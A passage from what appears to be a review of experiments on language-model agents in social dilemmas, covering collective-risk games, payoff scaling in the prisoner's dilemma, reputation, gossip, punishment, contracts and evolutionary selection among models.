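This defence fails at zero risk, because a contribution costs the player money and protects nobody. All the language models except GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed, mostly about as much as at any other risk. The prompt may partly explain this. In the original version, the group "must" reach the target and the player has no stated goal, so an agent could reasonably take reaching the target as the task. Replacing "must", "disaster" and "climate account" with neutral words made little difference. At zero risk, 245 of 300 agents contributed something, compared with 240 before. Adding the selfish goal cut the number to 132 and brought the average contributions of Claude and Gemini close to zero.

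Much of the waste at zero risk therefore occurred because the prompt stated no goal, which an operator could fix with one sentence. Adding that sentence did not make most of the models weigh the size of the risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at 10% to the fair share at 90%. Claude and Gemini now distinguished no risk from some risk, but they already contributed the full fair share at 10%, as a very risk-averse player would. Huynh and colleagues tested only one phrasing of the goal and no matching prompt with a group goal, so either the clarity of the instruction or its selfishness could have caused the change.

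Other details of the prompt also affected the results. The original prompt mentions the equal split twice, for instance as "an average of 2 per player per round". When the researchers deleted both mentions, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18 to 35 units, and its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it. They earned less than half as much, because they contributed more than the target required. One rewording that kept every rule lowered Grok's average from 35 units to 21. Any of these averages would be an unreliable basis for forecasting the behavior of agents with different prompts.

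The success rate alone would also mislead. Gemini and Grok groups both reached the target in every game, but over the whole range of risks Gemini lost 21% of the best attainable payoff and Grok lost 80%. Grok groups typically had 120 units in the pool by the seventh round and then contributed another 13 units per player. Qwen, by contrast, contributed too little. It gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then, in 95% of cases, nothing in the tenth, so its groups missed the target in 108 of 110 games. If every agent had repeated its ninth move, all 110 would have succeeded. Defecting in the last round is a standard prediction for repeated social dilemmas of known length, but Qwen's defection was not strategic, since it skipped the payment about equally often whether or not the group needed it.

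### Correct answers and unchanged play

One possible explanation is that the language models did not understand the game. To check, Huynh and colleagues interrupted 150 games to ask the models questions, using separate calls that the playing agents never saw. All five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly, but this is weak evidence that they understood the game, because the answers were in the prompt.

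The models were also asked a harder question, whether a player ends up with more cash on average by contributing the fair share throughout in a group that succeeds or by contributing nothing in a group that fails. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At 10% risk, these three almost always answered that contributing nothing leaves more cash, and at 90% they mostly answered the opposite. Yet the players whose positions they were asked about contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen answered that contributing nothing leaves more cash all 90 times, including at 90% risk, but still contributed 18 units.

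This does not prove that an agent knew the better move and chose not to make it. The question describes the two plans and asks the agent to compare them, while the request for a move does neither, so the language model may never have compared them during play. A risk-averse player could also answer correctly about averages and still prefer the safe option. The researchers did not ask the question at zero risk, where risk aversion could not explain the choice. It is fairly safe to draw the narrower conclusion that a developer who tests an agent's understanding with a quiz learns little about how it will play.

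### Responses to other players

The agents responded more to one another than to the risk. In another 1,000 games, Huynh and colleagues had one language model play with five scripted players who always contributed 0, always 2, always 4, or the permitted amount closest to the group's last average. They did not tell the language model that the other players were scripted.

The best response is to contribute nothing both when the five other players always contribute 0, because the target is out of reach, and when they always contribute 4, because they reach it alone. No language model did this in any of the 500 games of these two kinds. The language models played optimally in 186 of all 1,000 games, and in each of those the optimal total was the fair share, which they tended to contribute anyway.

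That standard is too strict, because an agent that does not know its partners needs a round or two to learn how they play, and a single early contribution rules out a perfect score. Contributions made after the outcome was settled, usually after the sixth round, are fairer evidence. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped contributing at that point. Qwen contributed another 12 units when the others gave nothing and 8 when they gave the maximum, while Grok contributed another 11 and 16 in the same two cases. Some of this may be bad arithmetic, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, though the other three models evidently added them up correctly.

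In games with partners who contributed fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always made the best response. The models did not always adjust to their partners in a sensible direction. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 4.5 units when the others contributed the maximum, which is close to the best response. Qwen contributed 30 units when nobody else gave anything, but 18 when everyone else contributed the fair share. Grok's total depended mostly on its own first move, which it tended to repeat.

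Such habits matter more when different language models share a group. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games at the three risk levels used for mixed groups, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. Groups of five Claude agents, which tend to pay slightly more than the fair share, and one Qwen agent reached it in all 30. When the other agents pay exactly the fair share, the group misses the target if one agent skips its last payment.

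### Which language model selection favours

Even if agents barely respond to risk within the game, a change in risk can affect a population by changing which language models people copy. Huynh and colleagues had every pair of language models play together in 1,500 games, with one to five agents running the first model in the pair. They used the average payoffs in an evolutionary model that treats each language model as one strategy, with payoff-based imitation and rare mutation. Exact copying is a reasonable assumption here because a user who switches to a competitor's product gets the same language model as that product's other users.

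Their results at 90% risk show why population size matters. In groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent, the Qwen agent could expect 9.5 units and each Gemini agent 9.2, since most of these groups missed the target. If the six are the whole population, the Qwen agent is slightly ahead, and a Gemini agent that compares itself with it copies it 59% of the time. Now put the same Qwen agent in a population of 30 that forms random groups of six. It still expects 9.5. But a given Gemini agent meets it only 5 times in 29 and otherwise earns 20, which gives an average of

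$$\tfrac{5}{29}\times 9.2 + \tfrac{24}{29}\times 20 \approx 18.1$$

The Qwen agent is now far behind, and almost no other agents copy it. Even with seven agents in the population, the Gemini average of 11.0 puts it ahead.

The full calculation with all five language models gives the same result. In a population of six, Qwen, which contributes least relative to its groupmates, makes up the whole population 89% of the time at 10% risk, 66% at 50% and 47% at 90%. At 90% risk, the population of six reaches the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone picked the language model at random. In a population of 30, Gemini takes over almost completely at 50% and 90% risk, and at 90% every game reaches the target.

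At 10% risk, selection favours Qwen in the larger population too, although groups of Qwen agents earn only about 19.5 of an attainable 36 units per player. None of the five language models keeps its money at low risk, so selection cannot favour that strategy. In a market with a handful of products, imitation can therefore spread the best one available but cannot create a better one.

When risk rises from 10% to 90%, selection in the larger population therefore favours Gemini instead of Qwen, although neither model changes its play much. This shift would raise the average contribution only slightly, from 18.4 to 20 units, but would raise the success rate from zero to 100%.

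The favoured language models stay the same under stronger selection and in populations of 60 and 120, but this result is less robust when selection is weak. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, no language model dominates a population of six more than 34% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna ranks first at 50% and 90% risk. Removing one of the candidates can also change which model ranks first. Each payoff in a mixed group is an average over only ten games, and within each condition the agents of one kind sat in the same block of seats, which could matter if position affects play. The effect of population size is better supported because it follows from the payoff comparison within a group.

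### Multiplying every payoff

Agents might also react to numbers they should ignore, such as a constant that multiplies every payoff, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests this with 10,000 pairings of two copies of the same language model. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds and knew the length in advance. Payoffs were penalties to minimise. Each agent received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the cooperator received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by one of ten constants from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

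The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at three of the scales, with the lowest and highest figures across all ten.

| Language model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 37.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 43.8 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 49.4 |
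| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 27.4 | 91.0 |

Cooperation varied more than chance would explain in all five models, but not in a common direction. GPT and Grok became more cooperative as the numbers grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. The average across the five does not describe any of them, and its range is only 15 percentage points because their changes partly cancel.

Grok's cooperation rose and fell as the stakes increased, from 82% of moves at a scale of 0.25 to 63% at 0.5, 91% at 2, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. A response to higher stakes would presumably be gradual, so the language models may instead be reacting to how the numbers are written. Penalties such as 0.02 and 0.06 are rarer in text than 2 and 6, and the largest changes came at the small scales. Most of the language models also varied at least as much in the first round, when they had no history to react to, as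 they did later. The paper lists other possible causes, including the parts of the prompt that do not scale and each company's training, but its design cannot separate them.

The size of the effect also differed between prompt languages. Grok's cooperation varied by 86 percentage points across the scales in English and by 38 in Chinese. These differences are hard to attribute to language itself, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts describe penalties and then ask the agent to maximise its reward. The researchers kept that wording from an earlier test suite so that their results would be comparable.

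All five language models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative, as long as no penalty shown was larger than 1. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini behaved as instructed, but Qwen and Grok did the reverse at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated in 80% of moves when told it was selfish and 7% when told it was cooperative. The most likely reason, according to the paper, is that the story concerns two suspects under interrogation, and an agent told to be cooperative may cooperate with the police. If so, some of the moves counted as defection came from agents that misunderstood whom they were supposed to help.

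People also play differently when the stakes change, so doing so does not by itself distinguish language models from people. In the human experiments the paper cites, larger stakes usually had modest effects, mostly in one direction within a given game and clearest when the money was large relative to participants' income. Language models' play shifted by up to 64 points, in opposite directions for different models, which does not resemble the human results. The comparison is loose, however, because a person playing for ten times as much money has more to lose, while a language model loses nothing whatever number is in its prompt.

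### Comparison with an evolutionary model

The same paper also models selection under these payoffs. In its evolutionary model, 100 players copy one another's strategies based on payoffs. The four strategies are unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Larger payoffs strengthen selection, so unconditional defection is one of several strategies in the population at the smallest payoff scale but makes up nearly the whole population at the largest. Its long-run share was higher at the largest scale than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

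Across the language models as a whole, the share of agents whose play most resembled unconditional defection instead fell from about 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest. GPT and Grok account for the whole decline. In the other three models, the share rose by between 1 and 6 percentage points.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* warns against concluding that the evolutionary model failed. The agents were fixed, so there was no selection among rules. The experiment contradicts only the prediction that a fixed agent caring about nothing but its penalties will play the same way at every scale. Testing the evolutionary prediction would require letting agents or their users copy higher earners, then checking whether defection spreads faster or further when payoffs are larger.

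The comparison also relies on sorting real play into four strategies, which is difficult. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network on simulated games between players with known strategies, then applied it to prisoner's dilemma games between language models. They kept only labels that the network gave a probability above 90%. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for both GPT-4o (34%) and Llama 3.1 405B (47%).

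The later payoff-scaling experiment gives reason to doubt such figures. It used a similar network but also checked each game against the exact rules. About 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat, and 97% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift, fitted none of the four rules exactly. The network has to choose one of the four rules even when none fits exactly, and its confidence shows only that the other three fit worse. All five language models also tended to repeat their own last move more than they responded to their partner's. In the standard theory, reciprocity protects cooperation from defectors, so an evolutionary model that treats these agents as tit-for-tat players would probably overestimate how well they resist defectors.

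### Changing the return on a contribution

In the same 2025 study, Huynh and colleagues varied the multiplier in a public goods game, which changes a real incentive. Three agents each chose whether to contribute 10 units in each of ten rounds, with a multiplier of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. A contributor gets back a third of its own multiplied contribution, so contributing leaves it 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units worse off than not contributing, whatever the others do. The agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, all now well behind current systems, and they played in English and Vietnamese.

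All three language models cooperated more when the multiplier was higher, in both languages and in most rounds. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and fell as the game went on, more steeply in Vietnamese. Agents whose prompt called them selfish contributed about 2% of the time or less, so a word in the prompt could outweigh the incentive at these multipliers.

Huynh and colleagues regard the effect of the multiplier as consistent with game theory, but that depends on the version of the theory. A player who simply maximises its own payoff should contribute nothing at any of the three multipliers. The replicator equation also leads to zero cooperation in each case, though about 19 times more slowly at 2.9 than at 1.1. But if 1% of players switch at random per unit of time, the equation with mutation from the previous section settles at about 2% cooperation for a multiplier of 1.1, 3% for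 2.0 and 22% for 2.9. This version correctly predicts that cooperation rises with the multiplier. So does the simple idea that an agent gives more readily when it loses less by giving, which doesn't depend on selection, a process absent from these games.

The evidence is also thin, since each curve averages only six to ten runs, and some of it conflicts. In their collective-risk paper, Huynh and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in which contributions could stay the same even when the public good returned nothing. All three multipliers in the 2025 experiment were below the group size. A multiplier above the group size, such as 3.5 with three players, would be a sharper test, because the replicator equation then predicts that cooperation takes over.

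## Repetition, reputation, punishment and contracts

Raising the multiplier reduces how much a player loses by contributing. Where contributing still means a loss, people also sustain cooperation by dealing repeatedly with the same partners, asking around about strangers, punishing free riders and signing contracts. Game theory gives conditions under which these arrangements can work. In tests with language model agents, some worked far better than others even where the conditions held.

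### When reciprocity can pay

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the cooperator it exploits earns 0. After each round, the same two players play again with probability δ. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2 in every round. Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

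$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7.

This condition guarantees only that neither player gains by being the first to defect. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is. In a very large population that contains only permanent retaliators and unconditional defectors, the retaliators earn more than the defectors if their share is above

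$$x^* = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

which is one quarter at δ = 0.8 and one ninth at δ = 0.9. Replicator dynamics leads to full cooperation from any share above this point and to full defection from any share below it. A forecaster therefore needs to know the starting mixture as well as δ.

Cooperation should break down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

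*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5, an older family of language models from Alibaba. Groups of four agents received 20 tokens each per round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Permanent retaliation can sustain full contributions in this game if δ is at least 1/2, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. The prompt announced either ten rounds or an 80% chance of another round after each one. The largest language model, after training to follow instructions, contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain, while the smaller models' contributions did not differ. The largest model's difference is in the predicted direction, but backward reasoning probably doesn't explain it, because the model almost always kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round.

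Teo interprets the agents' behavior using level-k theory, in which a level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. The agents seem to pick a level that suits the general type of game and keep to it rather than work through the particular game. This may apply only to small language models, since Teo cites a benchmark in which more capable models do defect in the last round.

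### Reputation among strangers

If players rarely meet twice, they can't retaliate in person, but they can refuse to help people with a bad record. In the donation game, one player can pay a cost *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Under image scoring, a player who helped last time has a good image and a player who refused has a bad one. Discriminators help everyone except those they know to have a bad image, and they know a recipient's image with probability *q*. If each player gives once and receives once per round, a discriminator among discriminators earns *b* − *c*. A lone defector receives help only from those who don't know its image, and earns *b*(1 − *q*). Defectors cannot spread if

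$$qb > c$$

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, donors must know the recipient's image more than a third of the time.

Image scoring keeps out defectors but not unconditional helpers, who help everyone. Suppose that *q* = 1. A discriminator who refuses a defector saves 1 unit, but the refusal gives it a bad image, and it loses 3 units when the next discriminator refuses to help it. An unconditional helper always has a good image, so it does better than a discriminator when there are a few defectors and equally well when there are none. Unconditional helpers can therefore accumulate. Because they help defectors too, a rare defector earns more than 2 units per round once they make up more than two thirds of the population. This is more than anyone else earns, so defection spreads.

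The standard remedy is a norm that excuses players for refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Observers then need to know whom a player refused to help, and perhaps whom that person had refused before.

### Six language models and four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such mechanisms in *CoopEval*, using the same agents for each: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every agent to maximise its own points.

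The agents played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma above, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and a partner decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Both would like to settle on 5, but each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

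The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. With repetition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds, and after each round there was a 0.8 probability of another. With reputation, partners changed every round and each agent saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

With mediation, agents could let a third party move for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and moving for oneself earns at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than moving for oneself.

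Contracts were promises of payment that depended on the players' actions. Suppose each player must pay the other 1.5 units if the other cooperates. Against a cooperator, a player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. Against a defector, the player earns 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both cooperate, the payments cancel. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, voted on them, and then each decided whether to use the winning proposal.

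Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium in these games. If an outcome is better for every player than some equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that produces it. For repetition and reputation, the proof also requires δ to be high enough. For the simpler version of reputation, it establishes only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which may rely on threats that players would not want to carry out.

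The table shows average welfare, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics changed the shares of the six language models.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
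| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not run |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not run |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any of these mechanisms, every language model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, as the theory predicts for players who care only about their own points. All the mechanisms raised average welfare, though by very different amounts, and their ranking depended on the game. Repetition did best in the trust game, where most of the language models had trouble designing a good contract, while contracts did best by a wide margin in the public goods game. Each combination of language models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results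 for any single pairing.

### Why the theorem did not predict the ranking

The theorem shows that each mechanism has a cooperative equilibrium, but each also has one in which everyone defects and rejects any contract. The theorem gives no reason to expect agents to reach the cooperative equilibrium.

The mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to assume about the others. Once players have accepted a good contract, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do. With repetition, an agent has to expect its partner to reciprocate. With reputation, it has to expect future strangers to read its record and judge that record by roughly the standards the agent has in mind. This difference would explain the order of the averages. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation, since 58% of explanations under reputation mentioned uncertainty about what the others intended,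 more than under any other mechanism.

Contracts and mediators also let one agent's competence benefit the whole group, because the group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

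Average welfare was lower with the fuller reputation record in all four games. This was unexpected, because observers need the extra information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models handle long histories badly. But the evidence that extra information does harm is weaker than the averages imply, because the fuller record did better in two of the five combinations of memory length and continuation probability tested in the prisoner's dilemma. It is safer to conclude that the agents did not use the extra information consistently.

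Making further rounds more likely did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler kind of reputation, welfare fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. With repetition, welfare at the same probabilities was 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84. Since all three probabilities exceed the threshold of 1/2, equilibrium analysis does not imply that cooperation should rise, but it gives no reason for a fall.

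Part of the fall could come from the scoring. Every game ran for 15 rounds, and each round was weighted by the chance of reaching it. The first round therefore counts for about 30% of the score at a continuation probability of 0.7, but for little more than 10% at 0.9. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so cooperation probably declined after the first round. If so, a higher continuation probability would lower the score even if no agent reacted to it.

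### What selection changed

For the last column of the table, Tewolde and colleagues treated each language model as a strategy, started with equal shares of all six models, and ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps. They did not do this for reputation, where an agent's payoff depends on a changing set of partners rather than a fixed match-up.

Selection lowered welfare when there was no mechanism and raised it almost to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts, both in the direction theory predicts. The results also show that a snapshot of a mixed population can be misleading. In the repeated public goods game, welfare rose from 0.33 to 0.99, although no language model learned anything. Models that cooperated well with one another became more common, while GPT-4o and Qwen became less common.

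An early lead did not always last. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points in the initial mixture, more than the 1.5 each player gets if everyone cooperates. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. The margins of error are wide, especially for Claude. Qwen's advantage depended on payments from the other players, and its average fell to 1.47 as the population changed.

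These results support a prediction about which of six products would spread if all six started with equal shares. They don't show whether the cooperative population would resist a newcomer built to exploit it, because none of the products tested was built to do that. They also don't show what would happen if GPT-4o began with 90% of the users. Theory predicts that in repeated games a population can end in either cooperation or defection depending on where it starts, so using one starting point is a limited test.

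### Gossip and judgement

Reputation did much better when agents could talk about one another. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents play the donation game with partners they would never meet again. After each decision, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, which ranged from praise to criticism. The researchers prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game if

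$$\gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

where γ is the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. Without gossip, or with a known last round, the only equilibrium of the kind they consider is for everyone to refuse.

In the version with no fixed end and γ = 0.99, six of the eight language models never helped anyone without gossip. With gossip, all eight helped, in 60% to 100% of decisions. Lowering γ generally reduced cooperation. When the agents knew when the game would end, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly refused to help even with gossip. Some chat models kept helping, which was generous but not in their own interest. The theory therefore predicted the direction of several changes, and did so better for reasoning models.

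The experiment provides less evidence about whether such cooperation lasts, because each agent was a donor only four times per run. For some language models, results also varied considerably between the five runs.

Gossip may have worked better than the records in CoopEval because a message includes a judgment. An agent that reads "this player refused to help and deserves no help" doesn't have to work out how others will interpret the refusal. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a 0 or a 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents that 1 was good. Even then, several language models cooperated less than with full messages. Another possible reason is that CoopEval mixed different language models, which may find it harder to agree on a standard than copies of the same model.

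A standard can be bad even if all agents share it. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out which norms sustain cooperation in three-player public goods games when players sometimes make mistakes. The most robust norms share two rules. A player should contribute if both groupmates have good reputations, and a player in good standing may withhold its contribution if exactly one groupmate has a bad reputation. Of the 656 combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy that were stable when contributions were multiplied by 2, only the 128 that follow these rules remained stable when the multiplier was 1.1.

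The researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in such games, 50 times for each situation. Both tended to approve of contributing and disapprove of withholding almost regardless of who was in the group, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, they accepted withholding more often in a group with two bad members, but in a group with one they accepted it only in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" because they approve of helping free riders and don't excuse those who refuse.

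No agents played with these judgements, so the weakness is theoretical. In CoopEval, when a partner had just defected, agents defected in return 80% to 100% of the time. If agents punish defectors this readily and observers count the punishment as a defection, bad reputations would spread to players who were enforcing the norm. Testing this would require the same language models to judge and to play.

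### Fixed neighbours

On a network, each player keeps meeting the same few neighbours, so interactions fall between repeated play with one partner and encounters with strangers. In one widely used evolutionary model with weak selection, cooperators on a fixed network can cluster and spread if *b*/*c* is larger than the number of neighbours each player has.

Experiments with people give this some support. David Rand and colleagues found in 2014 that cooperation held steady on fixed networks where *b*/*c* exceeded the number of neighbours and declined where it did not. In 2012, Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had more than 1,200 people play a prisoner's dilemma either on a regular grid or on a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others, and cooperation was about the same in both. These findings are compatible because Rand and colleagues varied the payoffs and the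 number of neighbours, while Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues varied the shape of the network.

The difference between repetition and reputation in CoopEval suggests that keeping the same partners matters for language model agents. But CoopEval's groups of two or three are too small for cooperators to form clusters, so the result does not test the network condition. A proper test would vary *b*/*c* and the number of neighbours separately, and compare fixed neighbours with neighbours that change every round.

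### Punishment

Punishment can make free riding unprofitable even without future rounds. In Teo's public goods game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12 compared with contributing them. In the version with punishment, agents could assign points to one another after each round, and each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target. Five points against a free rider therefore turn the gain of 12 into a loss of 3. But punishing is itself a contribution to the group. A player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others saves tokens, so selection can remove the punishers first and then the contributors.

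People punish anyway, at least in the laboratory. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to about 15. With the Qwen agents, contributions fell slightly at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the smaller models punished high contributors more, which discourages contributing. The largest model punished low contributors, as a norm of cooperation requires, but its groups still gained nothing.

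Two features of the experiment weaken the contrast with people. The agents contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the final round without punishment, so they had less room to improve than the human groups. The software also treated any answer it couldn't read as zero points, so some of the agents' punishments may not have been counted. Neither feature explains why contributions fell. One possible reason is that small language models from a single family punish badly.

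In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that allowed neither. In a well-known human experiment with this design, by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, nearly everyone eventually moved to the group with sanctions, and contributions there came close to the maximum.

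Some language models ended up contributing about as much as people. Llama 3.3 70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini chose that group only 28% of the time, contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of decisions. Its contributions fell towards zero over the game.

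The successful groups hardly used punishment. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama handed out 0.06 and GPT-4o none. Rewards can encourage contributions if agents give them only to contributors, so the lack of punishment doesn't necessarily mean the models misunderstood the incentives. But it does leave open whether sanctions had any effect. The agents chose their own groups, and a language model inclined to contribute may also be inclined to join a group with rules. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed only 11 tokens.

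Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not bring better cooperation and may undermine it. Their 2025 comparison used early reasoning models and ran two of them only once. Later results cast doubt on whether reasoning generally undermines cooperation. In CoopEval, recent language models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it when no mechanism supported cooperation. In the gossip experiment, reasoning models went from never helping to helping most of the time once reputation made helping worthwhile. Reasoning models may respond more strongly to incentives, which would harm cooperation in some games and help it in others.

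Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found evidence that punishment does help. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, they made one of five agents a manager with the power to punish and reward the rest. The share of decisions in which agents contributed anything rose from 16% to 100% for Grok 3, and from 0% to between 56% and 76% for Qwen Plus. However, the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, while the baseline groups could not. In a separate experiment without a manager, communication alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%, and full communication raised Qwen's to 62%. Communication could therefore explain most of the apparent effect of punishment.

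### Agreement that the design builds in

The most favourable evidence for an evolutionary model of punishment comes from Warnakulasuriya and colleagues, whose agents split restaurant bills and copied one another's strategies. They set out to test a 1992 model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, which solves the problem of contributors who don't punish by including moralists. Moralists punish defectors, anyone who fails to punish defectors, and anyone who fails to punish those non-punishers. If moralists are common enough, failing to punish lowers an individual's payoff more than punishing does.

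The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, with eight agents running on Llama 3 70B. They used two starting mixtures of moralists, ordinary punishers, easy-going cooperators and reluctant cooperators, who defect until someone punishes them. When punishment lowered the punished agent's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's, the reluctant cooperators disappeared, and moralists, ordinary punishers or both remained. The researchers consider this a replication of the theory's prediction in a more realistic setting.

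The agreement is largely circular, because the strategies and the copying rule both came from evolutionary theory. The prompts contained the strategies, and the agents followed them every time. A formula, payoff-based imitation with β = 1, determined who copied whom. The language model therefore had little opportunity to produce a different result.

The simulations are also too few to show which strategy wins. Once nobody defects, moralists and ordinary punishers earn the same, so which one takes over depends only on chance. For example, a strategy that three of eight equally successful agents hold has a 3/8 probability of taking over.

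In two of the six simulations, however, the researchers left Llama to choose figures for the cost of punishing and of being punished. Reluctant cooperators took over in both, apparently because the penalties Llama chose were too small to outweigh the gain from defecting.

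## Shared resources managed by agents that talk

In a public goods game, every round begins with the same stakes, however badly the last one went. In a fishery, overfishing in one round leaves fewer fish for the next, because the fish that remain determine how many can regrow. Agents that want to preserve the stock can therefore also fail by misjudging how much they can take.

### A simple harvest model

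Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a standard model of fishing. An agent that fishes with effort *e*, between 0 and 1, in a lake with stock *R* catches

$$h = \alpha\, e\, R$$

where α measures how efficient fishing is. The remaining fish then multiply, fastest when the lake is half full. Suppose some agents fish lightly, with effort $e_L$, and others heavily, with effort $e_H$. They all fish the same lake, so in every round a heavy fisher out-earns a light one by

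$$\alpha\,(e_H - e_L)\,R$$

This lead shrinks as the stock shrinks, but it never changes sign. Payoff-based imitation therefore spreads heavy fishing even while everyone's catch declines.

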